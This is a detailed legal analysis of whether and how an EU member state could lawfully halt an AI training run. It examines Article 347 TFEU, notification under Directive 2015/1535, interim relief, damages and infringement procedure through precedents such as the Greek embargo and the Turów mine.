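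When the United Kingdom imposed economic sanctions on Argentina during the Falklands conflict in 1982, the Council discussed them on the basis of this Article, and neither the Commission nor any other member state sued.

### The Greek embargo of 1994

The only case to test the Article properly arose from a dispute between Greece and its northern neighbour, then called the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia. Greece wanted the country to stop using the name "Macedonia" and to remove a Greek symbol, the star of Vergina, from its flag. Vanhamme (1994) recounts in *Order of the Court in Case C-120/94 R* that the country refused. On 16 February 1994 Greece closed the port of Thessaloniki to the country's trade, except for humanitarian goods.

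The Commission sued Greece in April and asked the CJEU to suspend the embargo while the case was pending. The Court refused on 29 June 1994, for reasons set out by White (1996) in *The Enforcement of European Union Law*. The Court could not tell whether Greece had broken EU law without examining the case in detail, and it could not yet judge whether Greece's conduct had caused the harm the Commission alleged. The Commission had also failed to show irreparable harm to traders in the EU, and harm to a non-member country did not count.

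In his opinion of 6 April 1995, Advocate General Jacobs found that the embargo broke the EU's common trade rules unless the Article justified it. He then considered Greece's two justifications separately.

Greece argued that public anger over its neighbour's conduct might lead to serious internal disturbances. According to one report, a million people, or a tenth of the population, attended a demonstration in Thessaloniki that March. The minister for European affairs, Theodoros Pangalos, said it was better to use the clause now than wait until people "started burning trucks in Skopje".

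Jacobs called Greece's evidence "vague and unsubstantiated". Because Article 347 can suspend all the ordinary rules of the internal market, he thought it required "a situation verging on a total collapse of internal security".

He was much more generous about the threat of war. He thought judges lack criteria for deciding whether international tension might lead to war, and that each state is best placed to assess the dangers created by its own history and geography. He therefore took Greece's point of view and concluded that, although the neighbour was poor and had a very small army, Greece was not acting "wholly unreasonably" in fearing war, even at some remote point.

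The last issue was whether Greece had made improper use of its powers. The only example Jacobs could think of was an embargo that served to protect domestic economic interests. The Commission suggested that Greece should have stopped only military and strategic goods. Jacobs thought many informed observers would call the embargo an overreaction, but that this was a political judgment a court is ill-equipped to make. He weighed only the EU's own interests, and the effect on EU trade was slight. According to Greek figures, the lost exports amounted to 0.067 per cent of the total.

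The Court never gave judgment, because the Commission withdrew the case after Greece and its neighbour signed an agreement in September 1995 and Greece lifted the embargo in October. Greece had wanted a ruling to clear its name. White also thinks the Commission should have continued the case, because the member states still do not know whether Greece broke the Treaty.

The timing is somewhat encouraging for State A. The embargo lasted almost 20 months, and the Court neither suspended it nor ruled on it. A 90-day training run would have ended long before the Advocate General's opinion.

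The opinion helps State A less than it first appears to, because it doesn't bind the Court and it concerned trade with a poor non-member country. State A would be disrupting business inside the internal market, possibly that of a company with customers in a dozen member states. If a court weighed the EU's interests as Jacobs did, they would count for much more against State A than they did against Greece.

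### Whether Greece consulted its partners

Accounts differ on whether Greece met its duty to consult. According to the record of the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 1994), Greece closed the port without consulting the Commission or the other member states. Stefanou and Xanthaki write that Greece announced its decision to the other states' ambassadors and through COREU, the telex network that EU foreign ministries used. Their article is sympathetic to Greece, and Stefanou was an adviser to the Hellenic Atlantic Treaty Association.

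Both accounts may be true, since a government can announce a decision without consulting others about it. White notes that the Commission apparently did not press the point in its main case and that Jacobs did not discuss it. Koutrakos, who believes Greece failed to comply, criticises this silence. State A should not count on similar leniency. If its message to the other governments describes the crisis, proposes joint steps and invites replies by a stated time, it will clearly have consulted them. Merely reporting the halt would leave them nothing to discuss.

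### The pandemic, the war in Ukraine and migration

Article 347 has played little part in litigation since 1995. Bellenghi found in 2025 that the case over the Greek embargo was still the only one brought under what is now Article 348. Only Advocates General had interpreted Article 347, because the Court had avoided the subject whenever a party raised it.

The COVID-19 pandemic would have been an obvious occasion to invoke Article 347. In early 2020, member states closed borders and restricted exports of medical equipment. Germany, for example, banned exports of certain protective equipment and then replaced the ban with a licensing requirement. But the litigation that followed concerned other provisions. The *Editorial comments* (2024) in the *Common Market Law Review* concluded that the Court had decided the COVID-19 cases with established legal tools.

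The EU has since adopted the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act of October 2024, a general framework for internal market crises. The Act gives State A another forum for raising an AI emergency, but it was not written to let one country suspend the Treaty freedoms.

The war in Ukraine has not produced a ruling on Article 347 either. When Poland and Hungary banned imports of Ukrainian grain in April 2023, mainly to protect their farmers from falling prices, the Commission responded with temporary EU restrictions. Even on Jacobs's generous view, supporting domestic prices would have been an improper use of Article 347.

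Governments have said more about a similar clause, Article 72 TFEU. It provides that the Treaty's rules on migration, borders and police cooperation do not affect the member states' responsibilities for law and order and internal security. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic relied on it after refusing to take in asylum seekers from Italy and Greece under an EU relocation scheme. They argued that each state alone could judge what its internal security required.

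The Court rejected this in 2020, as *Art. 72 TFEU as Seen by the Court of Justice* (de Verdelhan, 2024) explains. The Court applied the principle from *La Quadrature du Net* that a security purpose does not take a measure outside EU law. In theory, Article 72 might still allow a state to depart from EU legislation in exceptional circumstances. Lithuania also lost in 2022, after declaring an emergency over a large influx of migrants from Belarus, because it had referred to threats to public order only in general terms.

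State A can't use Article 72, since a halt order has nothing to do with migration or policing. But the migration cases suggest that if State A invoked "law and order" under Article 347, the Court would expect specific facts and would not leave their assessment entirely to the government.

### The narrow and the deferential reading

On the narrow reading, a court decides for itself whether one of Article 347's four situations exists. The state must prove that it does, and for internal disturbances the state must show something close to a collapse of order. *Johnston* and the migration cases support this reading.

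On the deferential reading, a court intervenes only if the government has made a manifest error or abused its power. Jacobs took this approach to the threat of war. Smit and Herzog take a similar view of the whole Article and would ask only whether a reasonable state could regard the situation as serious and the measures as necessary.

Most AI emergencies would be internal, and Jacobs was not deferential about internal disturbances. This is understandable, because a court can more easily establish whether the police have lost control of a city than whether a foreign government intends to go to war. A court that follows Jacobs would therefore be strict in the cases State A is most likely to bring.

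### How Article 348 works

Article 348 contains two procedures. Under the first, if a measure distorts competition in the internal market, the Commission must examine with the state concerned how to adjust the measure to the Treaty rules. A halt would distort competition because the developer's rivals could continue training. The Commission might ask State A to let the developer use its chips for other work, or to apply the same conditions to a rival's training run. State A has good reason to cooperate, since a small adjustment could prevent a lawsuit.

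The Commission or any other member state can also go straight to the Court, without the warning letters that come first in ordinary infringement proceedings, if it believes a state is making "improper use" of Articles 346 or 347. State B could bring such a case, for instance if it wanted to host the run. The Court gives its ruling in private. White explains this as protection for a state that must rely on secret information in its defence, while Bellenghi thinks the purpose is speed.

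The developer can't use Article 348, but it can contest the emergency in State A's courts. *Johnston* reached the Court of Justice this way, when an industrial tribunal in Belfast referred questions to it. A national judge who doubts that the conditions of Article 347 are met can do the same.

### Four situations

In each situation below, State A has issued a halt order and relies on Article 347. The quotations are from that Article.

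| Situation | Words met | Words not met | Narrow reading | Deferential reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts forecast a catastrophe, but there is no disorder | None | All | Fails | Fails |
| AI-driven attacks disable public services | "Serious"; "internal disturbances" if disorder follows | "Affecting the maintenance of law and order", as long as the police can do their work | Succeeds only if order is close to collapse | May succeed if disorder is widespread and the run contributes to it |
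| Riots over AI | "Internal disturbances affecting the maintenance of law and order" | "Serious", if the police can cope | Fails unless the state is losing control | Possible if the state needs large security forces |
| A foreign power threatens force over the training project | "Serious international tension constituting a threat of war" | None, if the threat is of armed force | Depends on proof that the threat is real | Probably succeeds |

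#### A forecast of catastrophe

Suppose State A's scientific advisers conclude that the finished model could escape human control and kill many people. There is no disturbance in State A, and no country is threatening war.

State A could argue that a clause for extreme emergencies must cover the worst one, and that waiting for disorder would be absurd if the disaster would be irreversible. This moral argument is serious, but it has little support in the text of Article 347, which mentions a threat only in relation to war. Pangalos's argument for acting before the trucks burned also did not persuade Jacobs that internal disturbances existed.

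The deferential reading of Article 347 can't make up for the lack of disorder, because it gives a government latitude in judging facts, and State A's government admits that there is no disorder. State A's proper ground is public security, which does not depend on disorder.

#### Attacks that disable public services

Much depends on what happens after the attack. Suppose AI agents shut down the computers of several hospitals for two days. Doctors postpone operations and some patients may die, but the police and the courts function normally. The attack gravely threatens public security but does not affect the maintenance of law and order.

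Now suppose the attacks also disable card payments and emergency telephone lines across the country for a week. Shops close, looting begins in several cities, and the government sends in the army. The situation then meets the wording of the Article, at least on the deferential reading. Even on the narrow reading, State A would have a good case if the police could no longer answer most calls for help.

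State A must still connect the disorder to the training run. If the agents doing the damage come from the run, stopping it removes their source. If criminals are using another company's released model, halting this run does not restore the telephone lines or public order, and the developer can raise the objection the Commission raised in *Campus Oil*. State A might answer that the unfinished model would make the attacks worse, but it would need test results to support that.

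If a foreign government is behind the attacks, State A may be able to rely on "war" or serious international tension instead. But proving who is responsible can take longer than the training run. The emergency may also end before the run does. Once the services are working and the streets are calm, there is no longer a disturbance, and State A has to replace its order with one based on public security.

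#### Riots over AI

Riots fit the wording of the Article more easily than any cyberattack, because they are internal disturbances in the ordinary sense, but they must also be serious enough. Lasok and Bridge, whom Stefanou and Xanthaki cite, would exclude local disturbances unless they require a large-scale intervention by the security forces. A few nights of violence outside one data centre would not be enough. Judging by Jacobs's response to the Greek case, a very large peaceful protest would not be enough either.

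Suppose instead that crowds attack data centres, ministries and power stations in ten cities, and the police run out of officers. State A could reasonably call this serious under the deferential reading, but under the narrow reading it would also have to show that it was close to losing control.

The developer would object that the rioters, not the company, are breaking the law. *Commission v France* (1997), an ordinary free movement case, supports this objection. For years French farmers had attacked lorries and shops that carried fruit and vegetables from other member states, and the authorities did little to stop them. France feared that firmer police action would provoke worse violence. The Court ruled that a state must act unless it can show that it could not deal with the consequences using the means at its disposal.

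State A should therefore protect the data centre first and record what this requires. Halting the training run on the first night would let a violent crowd decide which businesses may operate. A short halt becomes much easier to defend if State A has deployed every available officer and the violence is still spreading.

#### A foreign power that threatens force

If a nuclear-armed government announced that it would destroy the data centre unless training stopped by a certain date, and moved missiles closer to State A's border, this would be serious international tension constituting a threat of war. Jacobs accepted much weaker evidence from Greece, whose neighbour had threatened no attack. He also left it to the threatened state to decide how to respond, so a court that followed him would not ask whether State A should have relied on diplomacy or air defence instead.

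On the narrow reading, State A would have to prove that the threat was credible. The foreign government's public statements and troop movements would be strong evidence. A private warning that only State A's intelligence service had heard would be weaker evidence, though the state could present it to the Court in a closed hearing.

If the foreign government threatens only tariffs or an end to chip exports, there is tension but no threat of war. A threat to sabotage the data centre's software is a less clear case, and State A would have to explain why it expected the conflict to become armed.

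Article 347 may also apply if the threat is against State B, where the developer wants to continue training. According to Smit and Herzog, the Article covers tension between other countries, and sharing a border with a state that is at war or close to it may be enough. If State B came under attack, State A would also owe it aid and assistance under Article 42(7) of the Treaty on European Union. State A would then have its best justification for forbidding its own company to train in State B, which is otherwise the hardest order to defend.

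The developer's best reply would be that State A had invited the threat or was using it as a pretext. If emails showed that the ministry mainly wanted to help a domestic competitor, State A would be making improper use of the Article even if the missiles were real.

### An international agreement to stop training

None of these four situations involves an obligation that State A has accepted to maintain peace and international security. The usual examples of such obligations are duties under the United Nations Charter or within NATO. If the Security Council ordered states to stop certain training runs, State A could carry out that decision under Article 347. A joint appeal by heads of government would not count, however urgent, because it is not legally binding.

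State A might try to create an obligation by signing a treaty on AI training with a few like-minded countries. It could argue that Article 347 sets no time by which a state must have accepted the obligation. The developer would reply that a government can't release itself from EU law by signing such a treaty.

*Centro-Com* (1997) gives that reply some support. The United Kingdom had departed from EU rules on sanctions against Serbia and argued that this was a foreign policy choice outside EU law. The Court agreed that foreign policy belonged to the member states but held that they must follow EU trade rules when conducting it. A treaty with many parties and a real inspection system would be more convincing than one State A concluded shortly before the halt.

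### What remains in force during an emergency

Even if Article 347 applies, the developer keeps its fundamental rights. The European Convention on Human Rights lets a state suspend some of them in a war or other emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The European Court of Human Rights usually lets national authorities decide whether such an emergency exists. The Court of Justice has no equivalent doctrine. As Bellenghi explains, it applies the Charter's ordinary test to any interference with rights and takes the emergency into account when assessing proportionality. The data-centre operator could still claim compensation for an excessive burden.

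State A might also plead force majeure, which the Court accepts as a defence in infringement proceedings. It applies when a state could not comply with EU law because of events beyond its control, such as a flood that destroyed its records. State A would have chosen to stop the run, so it could hardly claim that compliance had been impossible.

If State A thinks its situation meets the terms of Article 347, it should rely on public security as its main ground and on Article 347 in the alternative. An order drafted only for Article 347 may lack any justification if a judge finds that law and order had not collapsed. An order that is specific, short and based on evidence can still be justified on public security grounds after such a finding. But an order not to train anywhere has so little chance under the ordinary rules that State A should issue it only if it could defend the order under Article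 347 alone.

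## Notifying the order and defending it in court

A halt order that satisfies every test in the Treaty can still be unenforceable if State A failed to notify the Commission in advance. This duty comes from *Directive (EU) 2015/1535 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), which sets out the procedure Italy followed for its AI bill. A member state must send the Commission any draft "technical regulation", explain why it is necessary, and wait for a standstill period to end before adopting it.

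### Which halt orders State A has to notify

Technical regulations include rules on what products must be like, general rules on online services, and laws that prohibit making a product or providing or using a service. "Online service" has the same meaning as in the e-Commerce Directive, which covers services that somebody normally pays for. A rule on such services counts as a technical regulation only if it is "of a general nature" and regulates them explicitly, not just incidentally.

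A general ban on large training runs will probably have to be notified if it also forbids data centres to host them, because renting out chips over the internet is an online service. If the ban binds only those who train models, State A could argue that it affects chip rental only incidentally. But if that argument failed, State A would lose the whole ban, so it should notify both versions.

State A might try to avoid the standstill by calling a model a manufactured product. Under Article 7(2) of the directive, a state must notify a ban on manufacture but doesn't have to wait, as long as the ban doesn't impede the free movement of products. A law that banned training but allowed the sale of models trained elsewhere might qualify. But the developer sells online access, which is a service, and the exemption would not cover a ban on hosting.

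State A normally does not have to notify an order against one named run or one company, because such an order is not of a general nature. It may have to notify the statute behind the order if that statute is a technical regulation. According to the European Commission's guide to the case law, a rule is a technical regulation only if it has legal effects of its own. In *CIA Security* (C-194/94), a Belgian law that required security firms to obtain government authorisation was not a technical regulation, but a decree that required approval of alarm systems was.

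A statute that only empowers a minister to halt dangerous runs probably affects no one until the minister uses that power. If the statute also requires data centres to get a permit for large runs, it affects them before the minister acts. State A could put the power and the permit scheme in separate laws, so that a mistake in notifying one does not endanger the other.

A member state must also notify a general rule against moving checkpoints abroad, because draft localisation requirements go through the same procedure under the 2018 regulation on non-personal data.

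### What the developer can do with an unnotified rule

The Court of Justice (1996) held in *CIA Security* that companies may invoke the duty to notify in a national court, which must then refuse to apply the unnotified regulation. The developer therefore only has to show that the ban is a technical regulation and that State A never notified the Commission of it. It doesn't have to show that the ban is disproportionate or that the danger is imaginary. A named-run order that depends on such a ban loses its legal basis.

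In *Unilever* (C-443/98), the Court of Justice (2000) extended this to contract disputes between companies. Unilever had delivered olive oil to an Italian buyer, which refused to pay because the labels did not comply with a new Italian law. Italy had notified the law but adopted it during the standstill. The Court held that the national judge had to disregard the law.

If the data-centre operator switches off the developer's machines to comply with a general ban that State A adopted too early, the operator can't use the ban as a defence against the developer's claim for breach of contract. A well-advised operator will therefore ask for proof of notification before switching anything off.

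### How long the draft has to wait

The ordinary standstill lasts three months from the day the Commission receives the draft. The European Commission's *The notification procedure in brief* explains that the Commission and the other member states examine the text during this time and may issue a detailed opinion if they see a barrier to free movement. The total wait depends on how they respond.

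| Event | Total wait from notification |
|---|---|
| No detailed opinion | 3 months |
| Detailed opinion on a rule on services | 4 months |
| Detailed opinion on a product rule | 6 months |
| Commission announces that it intends to propose EU legislation | 12 months, but not for rules on services |
| Commission finds that an EU proposal already covers the matter | 12 months, including for rules on services |
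| Council adopts its first-reading position during a 12-month wait | 18 months |

If State A receives a detailed opinion, it can still adopt the law after four months, but it risks infringement proceedings. It must first report how it will respond and, for a rule on services, give its reasons if it decides it can't follow the opinion. If parliament makes the ban stricter in the meantime, for instance by lowering the compute threshold, State A has to notify the draft again.

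The standstill also gives the developer advance warning. Notified drafts are public unless the state asks for confidentiality and gives reasons, and even a confidential draft goes to the other 26 governments, including State B's. A developer that starts a 90-day training run on the day of notification can finish before the ban becomes law.

A new general ban is almost useless against a training run already in progress, so State A needs a power that already exists. A government that expects to need such a power should pass and notify the statute before there is a particular run it wants to stop.

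### The urgency exception

Article 6(7) lets a state skip the standstill if serious and unforeseeable circumstances force it to legislate at once, with no time for consultation. The circumstances must concern public health or safety, or public policy if the law regulates services. State A must still notify the law and justify the urgency, and the Commission can act against a state that misuses the exception.

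The article does not mention public security by name, but an AI model that can attack hospitals plainly threatens public safety. The "unforeseeable" condition is harder to meet. The incidents of summer 2026 in State A's evidence file help prove that the danger is real, but they also help the developer argue that the government has known about it for months.

State A needs new evidence, such as a test result from last week showing that the current checkpoint can do something no earlier model could. Even then, the developer will ask why evidence about one training run justifies an immediate national law. The government has no urgent need to legislate if a minister can already stop that run. If the minister lacks that power, the government will have to explain why it did not ask for it earlier.

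### How the Commission postponed Austria's social media ban

A pending EU proposal can considerably delay a national law, as Austria learned in October 2026. On 28 July, Austria had notified the EU of a draft law setting a minimum age of 14 for video-sharing platforms with features considered harmful to children, such as autoplay and infinite scroll, according to MLex's *Austria notifies EU of under-14 curbs for risky video-sharing platforms* (2026). Kleine Zeitung's *EU legt Österreichs Social-Media-Verbot auf Eis* reported that the government wanted the ban to start in early 2027.

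In September, during the standstill, the Commission proposed its own law, the Kids Act, which would bar children under 13 from social media and allow only limited, supervised access up to the age of 15. At the end of October, the Commission postponed Austria's draft. Its time to respond ran out the same day, according to Știrile ProTV's *Comisia Europeană cere statelor membre să suspende legile naționale*. The Korea Times' *EU hits pause on country-level social media bans for children* reported that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it would postpone for 12 months any draft national laws that overlap with the future EU rules.

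The 12 months run from notification, so Austria has to wait until the end of July 2027. If the Council adopts its first-reading position before then, the wait extends to 18 months, until late January 2028. Kleine Zeitung did not expect the Kids Act itself before 2028.

Greece notified its rules earlier and was able to pass them. Yeni Şafak's *EU delays national child social media laws for bloc-wide rules* reported that, according to Regnier, the standstill periods for Greece and France had already ended when the Commission presented its proposal. The dates mattered more than the content, since Greece's age limit of 15 is stricter than Austria's.

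Austria's coalition disagreed about what to do next. Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, said it was unacceptable for Brussels to block national laws when the European one was unfinished. The vice-chancellor, Andreas Babler, promised to have the law ready for the day the standstill expires, according to *Interdicția rețelelor sociale pentru copii se lovește de Bruxelles*. The Neos, the smallest coalition party, preferred to prepare for the EU rules.

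Krone's *Brussels Halts Austria's Social Media Ban* pointed out that Austria could let the law take effect earlier if it accepted the risk of infringement proceedings. After *Unilever*, that would achieve little, because any platform Austria fined could ask an Austrian court to disregard the law.

### What an EU proposal on AI would do to State A's draft

Talk of EU legislation would not block a ban on large training runs if the ban is a rule on services. The letters and informal papers from Finland, Estonia and Hungary are not Commission proposals, and under Article 6(3) even a Commission announcement that it intends to propose legislation delays only product rules. Once the Commission presents a proposal on frontier AI to the Council and the European Parliament, it can extend State A's standstill to 12 months if the standstill is still running or if State A notifies its ban afterwards.

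If State A persuades the Commission to propose EU rules on dangerous training runs, it may therefore be unable to legislate nationally while the negotiations last. This is a reason to notify the national draft at least three months before the proposal is likely to appear.

A proposal has this effect only after the Commission announces that the draft covers the same matter. State A could ask the Commission not to announce this. But Regnier's reason for stopping Austria, that "a European problem requires a united European response", applies at least as well to AI.

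Two existing proposals could also delay State A's law. The proposed Kids Act covers AI assistants, so State A should keep rules on chatbots for minors out of its law on training. If the draft forbids moving checkpoints abroad, the Commission could find that this ban overlaps with the pending Digital Omnibus on data. State A could notify that clause separately so that it does not delay the rest.

The standstill does not stop a minister from using an existing power against one named training run, because it applies only to drafts of general rules.

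### The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act

The European Union's Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act might look like a faster route in a crisis. It has applied since 29 May 2026, according to Moberg's *Internal Market Emergency*, and lets the Council declare an "emergency mode" when a crisis severely disrupts free movement. The Commission proposes the mode, and the Council decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The mode lasts up to six months and can be renewed.

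State A does not have to wait for the emergency mode to be activated, because the Act gives governments no power to halt training. It mainly restricts what they may do. During the emergency mode, national responses must have a time limit and may not discriminate by nationality or by the location of a company's registered office. Governments also may not restrict cross-border services if doing so causes shortages of services that the Council has listed as relevant to the crisis.

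A 30-day halt of a named training run would comply with all this. An order not to train anywhere might not comply if it has no end date, or if the Council has listed cloud computing and the order disrupts its supply. The Council could not list AI chips, because the Act excludes semiconductors.

The Article 23 duty to send emergency measures to the Commission would not cover a halt order either. It applies only once the emergency mode is active, and it concerns restrictions on the movement of people.

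It is less clear whether the Act's limits can apply before the Council has activated the emergency mode. Article 21, which lists the prohibited measures, refers to measures taken during the emergency mode "and when responding to an internal market emergency". Moberg leans towards reading these as two conditions that must both be met, in which case Article 21 would have no effect before activation. Article 20 mentions the mode only in its heading, but it only repeats that national measures must be justified, proportionate and non-discriminatory.

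Moberg also raises a more serious possibility for State A, which is that the Act might count as harmonising emergency measures. A state could then no longer rely on the Treaty grounds in the usual way. He doesn't think this very likely. State A can answer that it is responding to a danger to its population, not to a disruption of the internal market, and that the Act leaves national security and law and order to the member states.

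### Asking a national judge to suspend the order

Once State A has issued the order, the developer will probably go to court within days and ask for interim measures to suspend it until the full judgment. That judgment may come long after the training run was due to end.

State A's courts can suspend the order even if its statute rules out suspension. In *Factortame* (C-213/89, 1990), fishing companies with mostly Spanish owners challenged a British act of 1988 that kept their boats off the British register. The House of Lords thought that English law barred it from granting an interim injunction against the government. The Court of Justice held that a national court must set aside a national rule that is the only obstacle to interim relief in a case about EU law.

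State A's own law sets the conditions for granting relief, but they must be no stricter for EU claims than for domestic ones and must not make relief practically impossible. Judges commonly consider how strong the case looks, whether waiting would cause irreparable harm, and whose interests weigh more.

State A has an advantage on the last two points. The developer mostly loses money, which a court can award later, whereas an attack on a hospital can't be undone. But a small company whose only product is the interrupted model may go bankrupt before judgment, and a judge may treat that as irreparable. The judge will also want to see the ministry's evidence. If the file contains only newspaper reports about other companies' models, the balance could easily favour the developer.

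The judge may also look for a compromise, such as letting the run continue if the developer cuts the agents off from the internet and an inspector confirms it. State A should decide in advance which conditions it could accept, because its order will look disproportionate if the ministry rejects every condition without giving reasons.

The national court may refer questions about EU law to the Court of Justice, and a court of last instance generally must. The Court takes about 17 months on average to answer. It can expedite a case, and it ruled in under ten weeks in *Wightman* (2018), which concerned whether the United Kingdom could revoke its decision to leave the EU. The Court's separate urgent procedure would not be available because, as Bellenghi notes, it is reserved for cases on freedom, security and justice, such as asylum and criminal law.

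While the case is pending, the national judge's interim decision determines whether training can continue. For a three-month training run, that decision will usually matter more than the eventual ruling from the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, so State A should present its best evidence and witnesses at the first hearing.

### Damages

If the order turns out to be unlawful, the developer can claim damages from State A under the conditions set in *Brasserie du Pêcheur* (C-46/93, 1996). A French brewery had stopped exporting to Germany in 1981 because its beer did not meet German purity rules, which the Court of Justice later found contrary to EU law. The brewery sued for its losses, and the Court held that a state must pay if it has breached a rule that gives rights to individuals, the breach is sufficiently serious, and the breach directly caused the loss.

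Articles 49 and 56 TFEU give such rights, so the dispute would be about whether the breach was serious enough. The Court asks whether the state manifestly and gravely disregarded the limits of its discretion. It considers how clear the rule was, whether the mistake was excusable, and whether an EU institution had contributed to it.

The lack of precedents protects State A here, because a reasonable government could get the law wrong. That protection is weaker if the Commission issued a detailed opinion against the law and State A ignored it. It is also weaker for an order not to train anywhere, because Article 19 of the Services Directive is fairly clear. A state that keeps its order in force after a judgment against it will almost certainly have to pay.

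Damages can include lost profits, which for a leading model could be far larger than the rent for idle chips. But a claimant must take reasonable steps to limit its loss. If the developer could have finished the model in State B two weeks late, it can claim for the two-week delay and the cost of moving, but could hardly claim for the loss of the model. State A would therefore owe less in damages if its order was easy to evade.

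Claims for damages can fail or take years. The brewery lost when its case returned to the German courts. The fishing companies in *Factortame* won, but the House of Lords did not confirm their right to damages until 1999, eleven years after parliament passed the act.

### Infringement proceedings and the Turów mine

The Commission can take State A to the Court of Justice under Article 258 TFEU. It must first send a letter of formal notice and then a reasoned opinion, its final warning. It usually allows two months for a reply to each, but can set much shorter deadlines in urgent cases. State B can also sue under Article 259, but it must first bring the matter to the Commission, which has three months to give its opinion. The Commission and State B can skip these steps only in a dispute about Article 347, by using Article 348.

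A short halt may escape this procedure, because the Court looks at whether the breach still existed at the deadline set in the reasoned opinion, and a 30-day order would normally have ended by then. The developer could still claim damages, and repeated 30-day orders would give the Commission time to pursue the case.

For a longer halt, the Commission or State B could ask the Court for interim measures once the case has begun. An example is the dispute over Turów, an open-cast lignite mine in Poland, close to the Czech border. The Czech government believed the mine was draining groundwater on its side.

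- **30 September 2020.** The Czech Republic brought the matter to the Commission.
- **26 February 2021.** It sued Poland and asked for interim measures.
- **21 May 2021.** The Court's vice-president ordered Poland to stop mining immediately.
- **20 September 2021.** Poland was still mining, so the vice-president ordered it to pay the EU €500,000 a day until it complied.
- **3 February 2022.** The two governments settled, with Poland promising €45 million, and the Czech Republic withdrew the case.

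Poland never stopped the mine. The Commission deducted the penalties, about €68.5 million, from Poland's EU funds, and Poland challenged the deduction in court. At the same rate, a state that defied an order for the last 45 days of a training run would owe €22.5 million, which a government that feared a catastrophe might well consider affordable.

The Court can act faster than it did over Turów. In July 2017 it took one week to order Poland to stop logging in the Białowieża forest. But a party asking for interim measures must show serious and irreparable harm, and in both Polish cases the harm was environmental. To have a halt order suspended, the Commission would have to rely mainly on commercial losses, which are usually reparable. The Court refused a similar request over the Greek embargo in 1994.

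Even so, State A can expect to lose the argument about interests, as Poland did, if it asserts a danger to national security without details. Poland had warned that closing the mine would endanger its electricity supply, but the vice-president found that it had not substantiated this.

State A would struggle to use this route to stop training in State B, because no EU rule clearly obliges State B to stop a training run. The Czech Republic, by contrast, could point to EU environmental rules that Poland appeared to have broken when it extended the mine's permit.

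### Who gains from delay

In the table, State A issues its order on day 45 of a 90-day run. The court durations are approximate, and national courts differ widely.

| Step | Usual duration | Who gains while it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Standstill for a new general ban | 3 to 12 months, at most 18 | The developer, because no ban applies yet |
| National decision on interim relief | Days to several weeks | State A, because the order normally stays in force |
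| Expedited preliminary ruling | 2 to 6 months | Whoever won on interim relief |
| Ordinary preliminary ruling | About 17 months | Whoever won on interim relief |
| Warnings before an infringement action | 4 months or more | State A |
| Interim order of the Court of Justice | 1 to 12 weeks after the action | State A |
| Infringement judgment | About 2 years after the action | State A |
| Damages claim | Several years | State A, although interest may accrue |
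| Finishing the run in State B with 10,000 chips | 45 days, plus the move | The developer |

The developer benefits from delay until the order takes effect, after which State A does. A government that starts with a general ban must wait three months before it can stop any training. One that already has the power to halt a named run can use it immediately, and the developer then has to persuade a judge to lift the order.

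Suppose State A orders a 30-day halt on day 45 and the developer goes to court two days later. On day 60, after hearing both sides, the judge refuses to suspend the order. The halt expires on day 75, before any court has decided whether it was lawful. The rest of the litigation will be about money, unless State A renews the order.

If the judge suspends the order on day 60 instead, the developer loses 15 days and finishes on day 105. State A can appeal, but the appeal would have to succeed within the remaining 45 days of training.

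A developer with 10,000 free chips in State B has less reason to care about either outcome. It can move the checkpoint on day 45, finish the model around day 90 or shortly after, and sue for the cost of the move later. If it could free up only 2,000 chips, the interim hearing would be by far its best chance of finishing on time.

### Protective equipment in 2020 and Ukrainian grain in 2023

Governments have sometimes restricted trade first and settled with the Commission later. On 4 March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Germany banned exports of protective equipment, even to other EU countries. The Commission objected, and in mid-March the EU began requiring licences for exports to countries outside the EU, which was meant to make barriers between member states unnecessary. Germany withdrew its restrictions on 19 March.

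The German restrictions lasted 15 days, and the Court of Justice never ruled on them. An ordinary infringement procedure would not have moved beyond the Commission's first letter in that time. Political pressure and an EU measure that dealt with the same shortage ended the restrictions.

The experience also left governments with doubts about acting alone. The *Exposé des motifs* to the Luxembourg government's draft rules for applying the Emergency and Resilience Act states that unilateral border closures worsened shortages of essential products such as masks.

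The Polish and Hungarian bans on Ukrainian grain lasted much longer. Slovakia and Bulgaria imposed their own within days, in April 2023. The Commission replied that trade policy belongs to the EU and that unilateral action was unacceptable. But on 2 May it restricted imports of Ukrainian wheat, maize, rapeseed and sunflower seed into those four countries and Romania, and offered €100 million in support for farmers. In return, the four governments lifted their bans.

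When the EU restrictions expired on 15 September, Poland, Hungary and Slovakia imposed national bans again. Ukraine complained to the World Trade Organization and then suspended its complaint. More than two years later, the three governments still had restrictions in place, and the Commission had not taken them to court.

This shows State A that the Commission often prefers negotiating to suing, particularly when several governments act together with their voters' support. A national measure can also push the EU to act, as happened in both episodes. A halt order might likewise lead the Commission to open talks with the developer sooner.

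Neither episode proves that the bans were lawful. The Commission decides for itself whether to sue, and its inaction doesn't bind a judge. The grain bans would be especially hard to defend, since they protected farmers' incomes and concerned imports from outside the EU, an area in which member states have much less power to act alone.

Unlike the grain bans, which hurt many traders and a country at war that needed its neighbours' goodwill, a halt order mainly hurts one company with lawyers and a great deal of money at stake. That company can ask a national judge to suspend the order the next morning, whatever the Commission decides.
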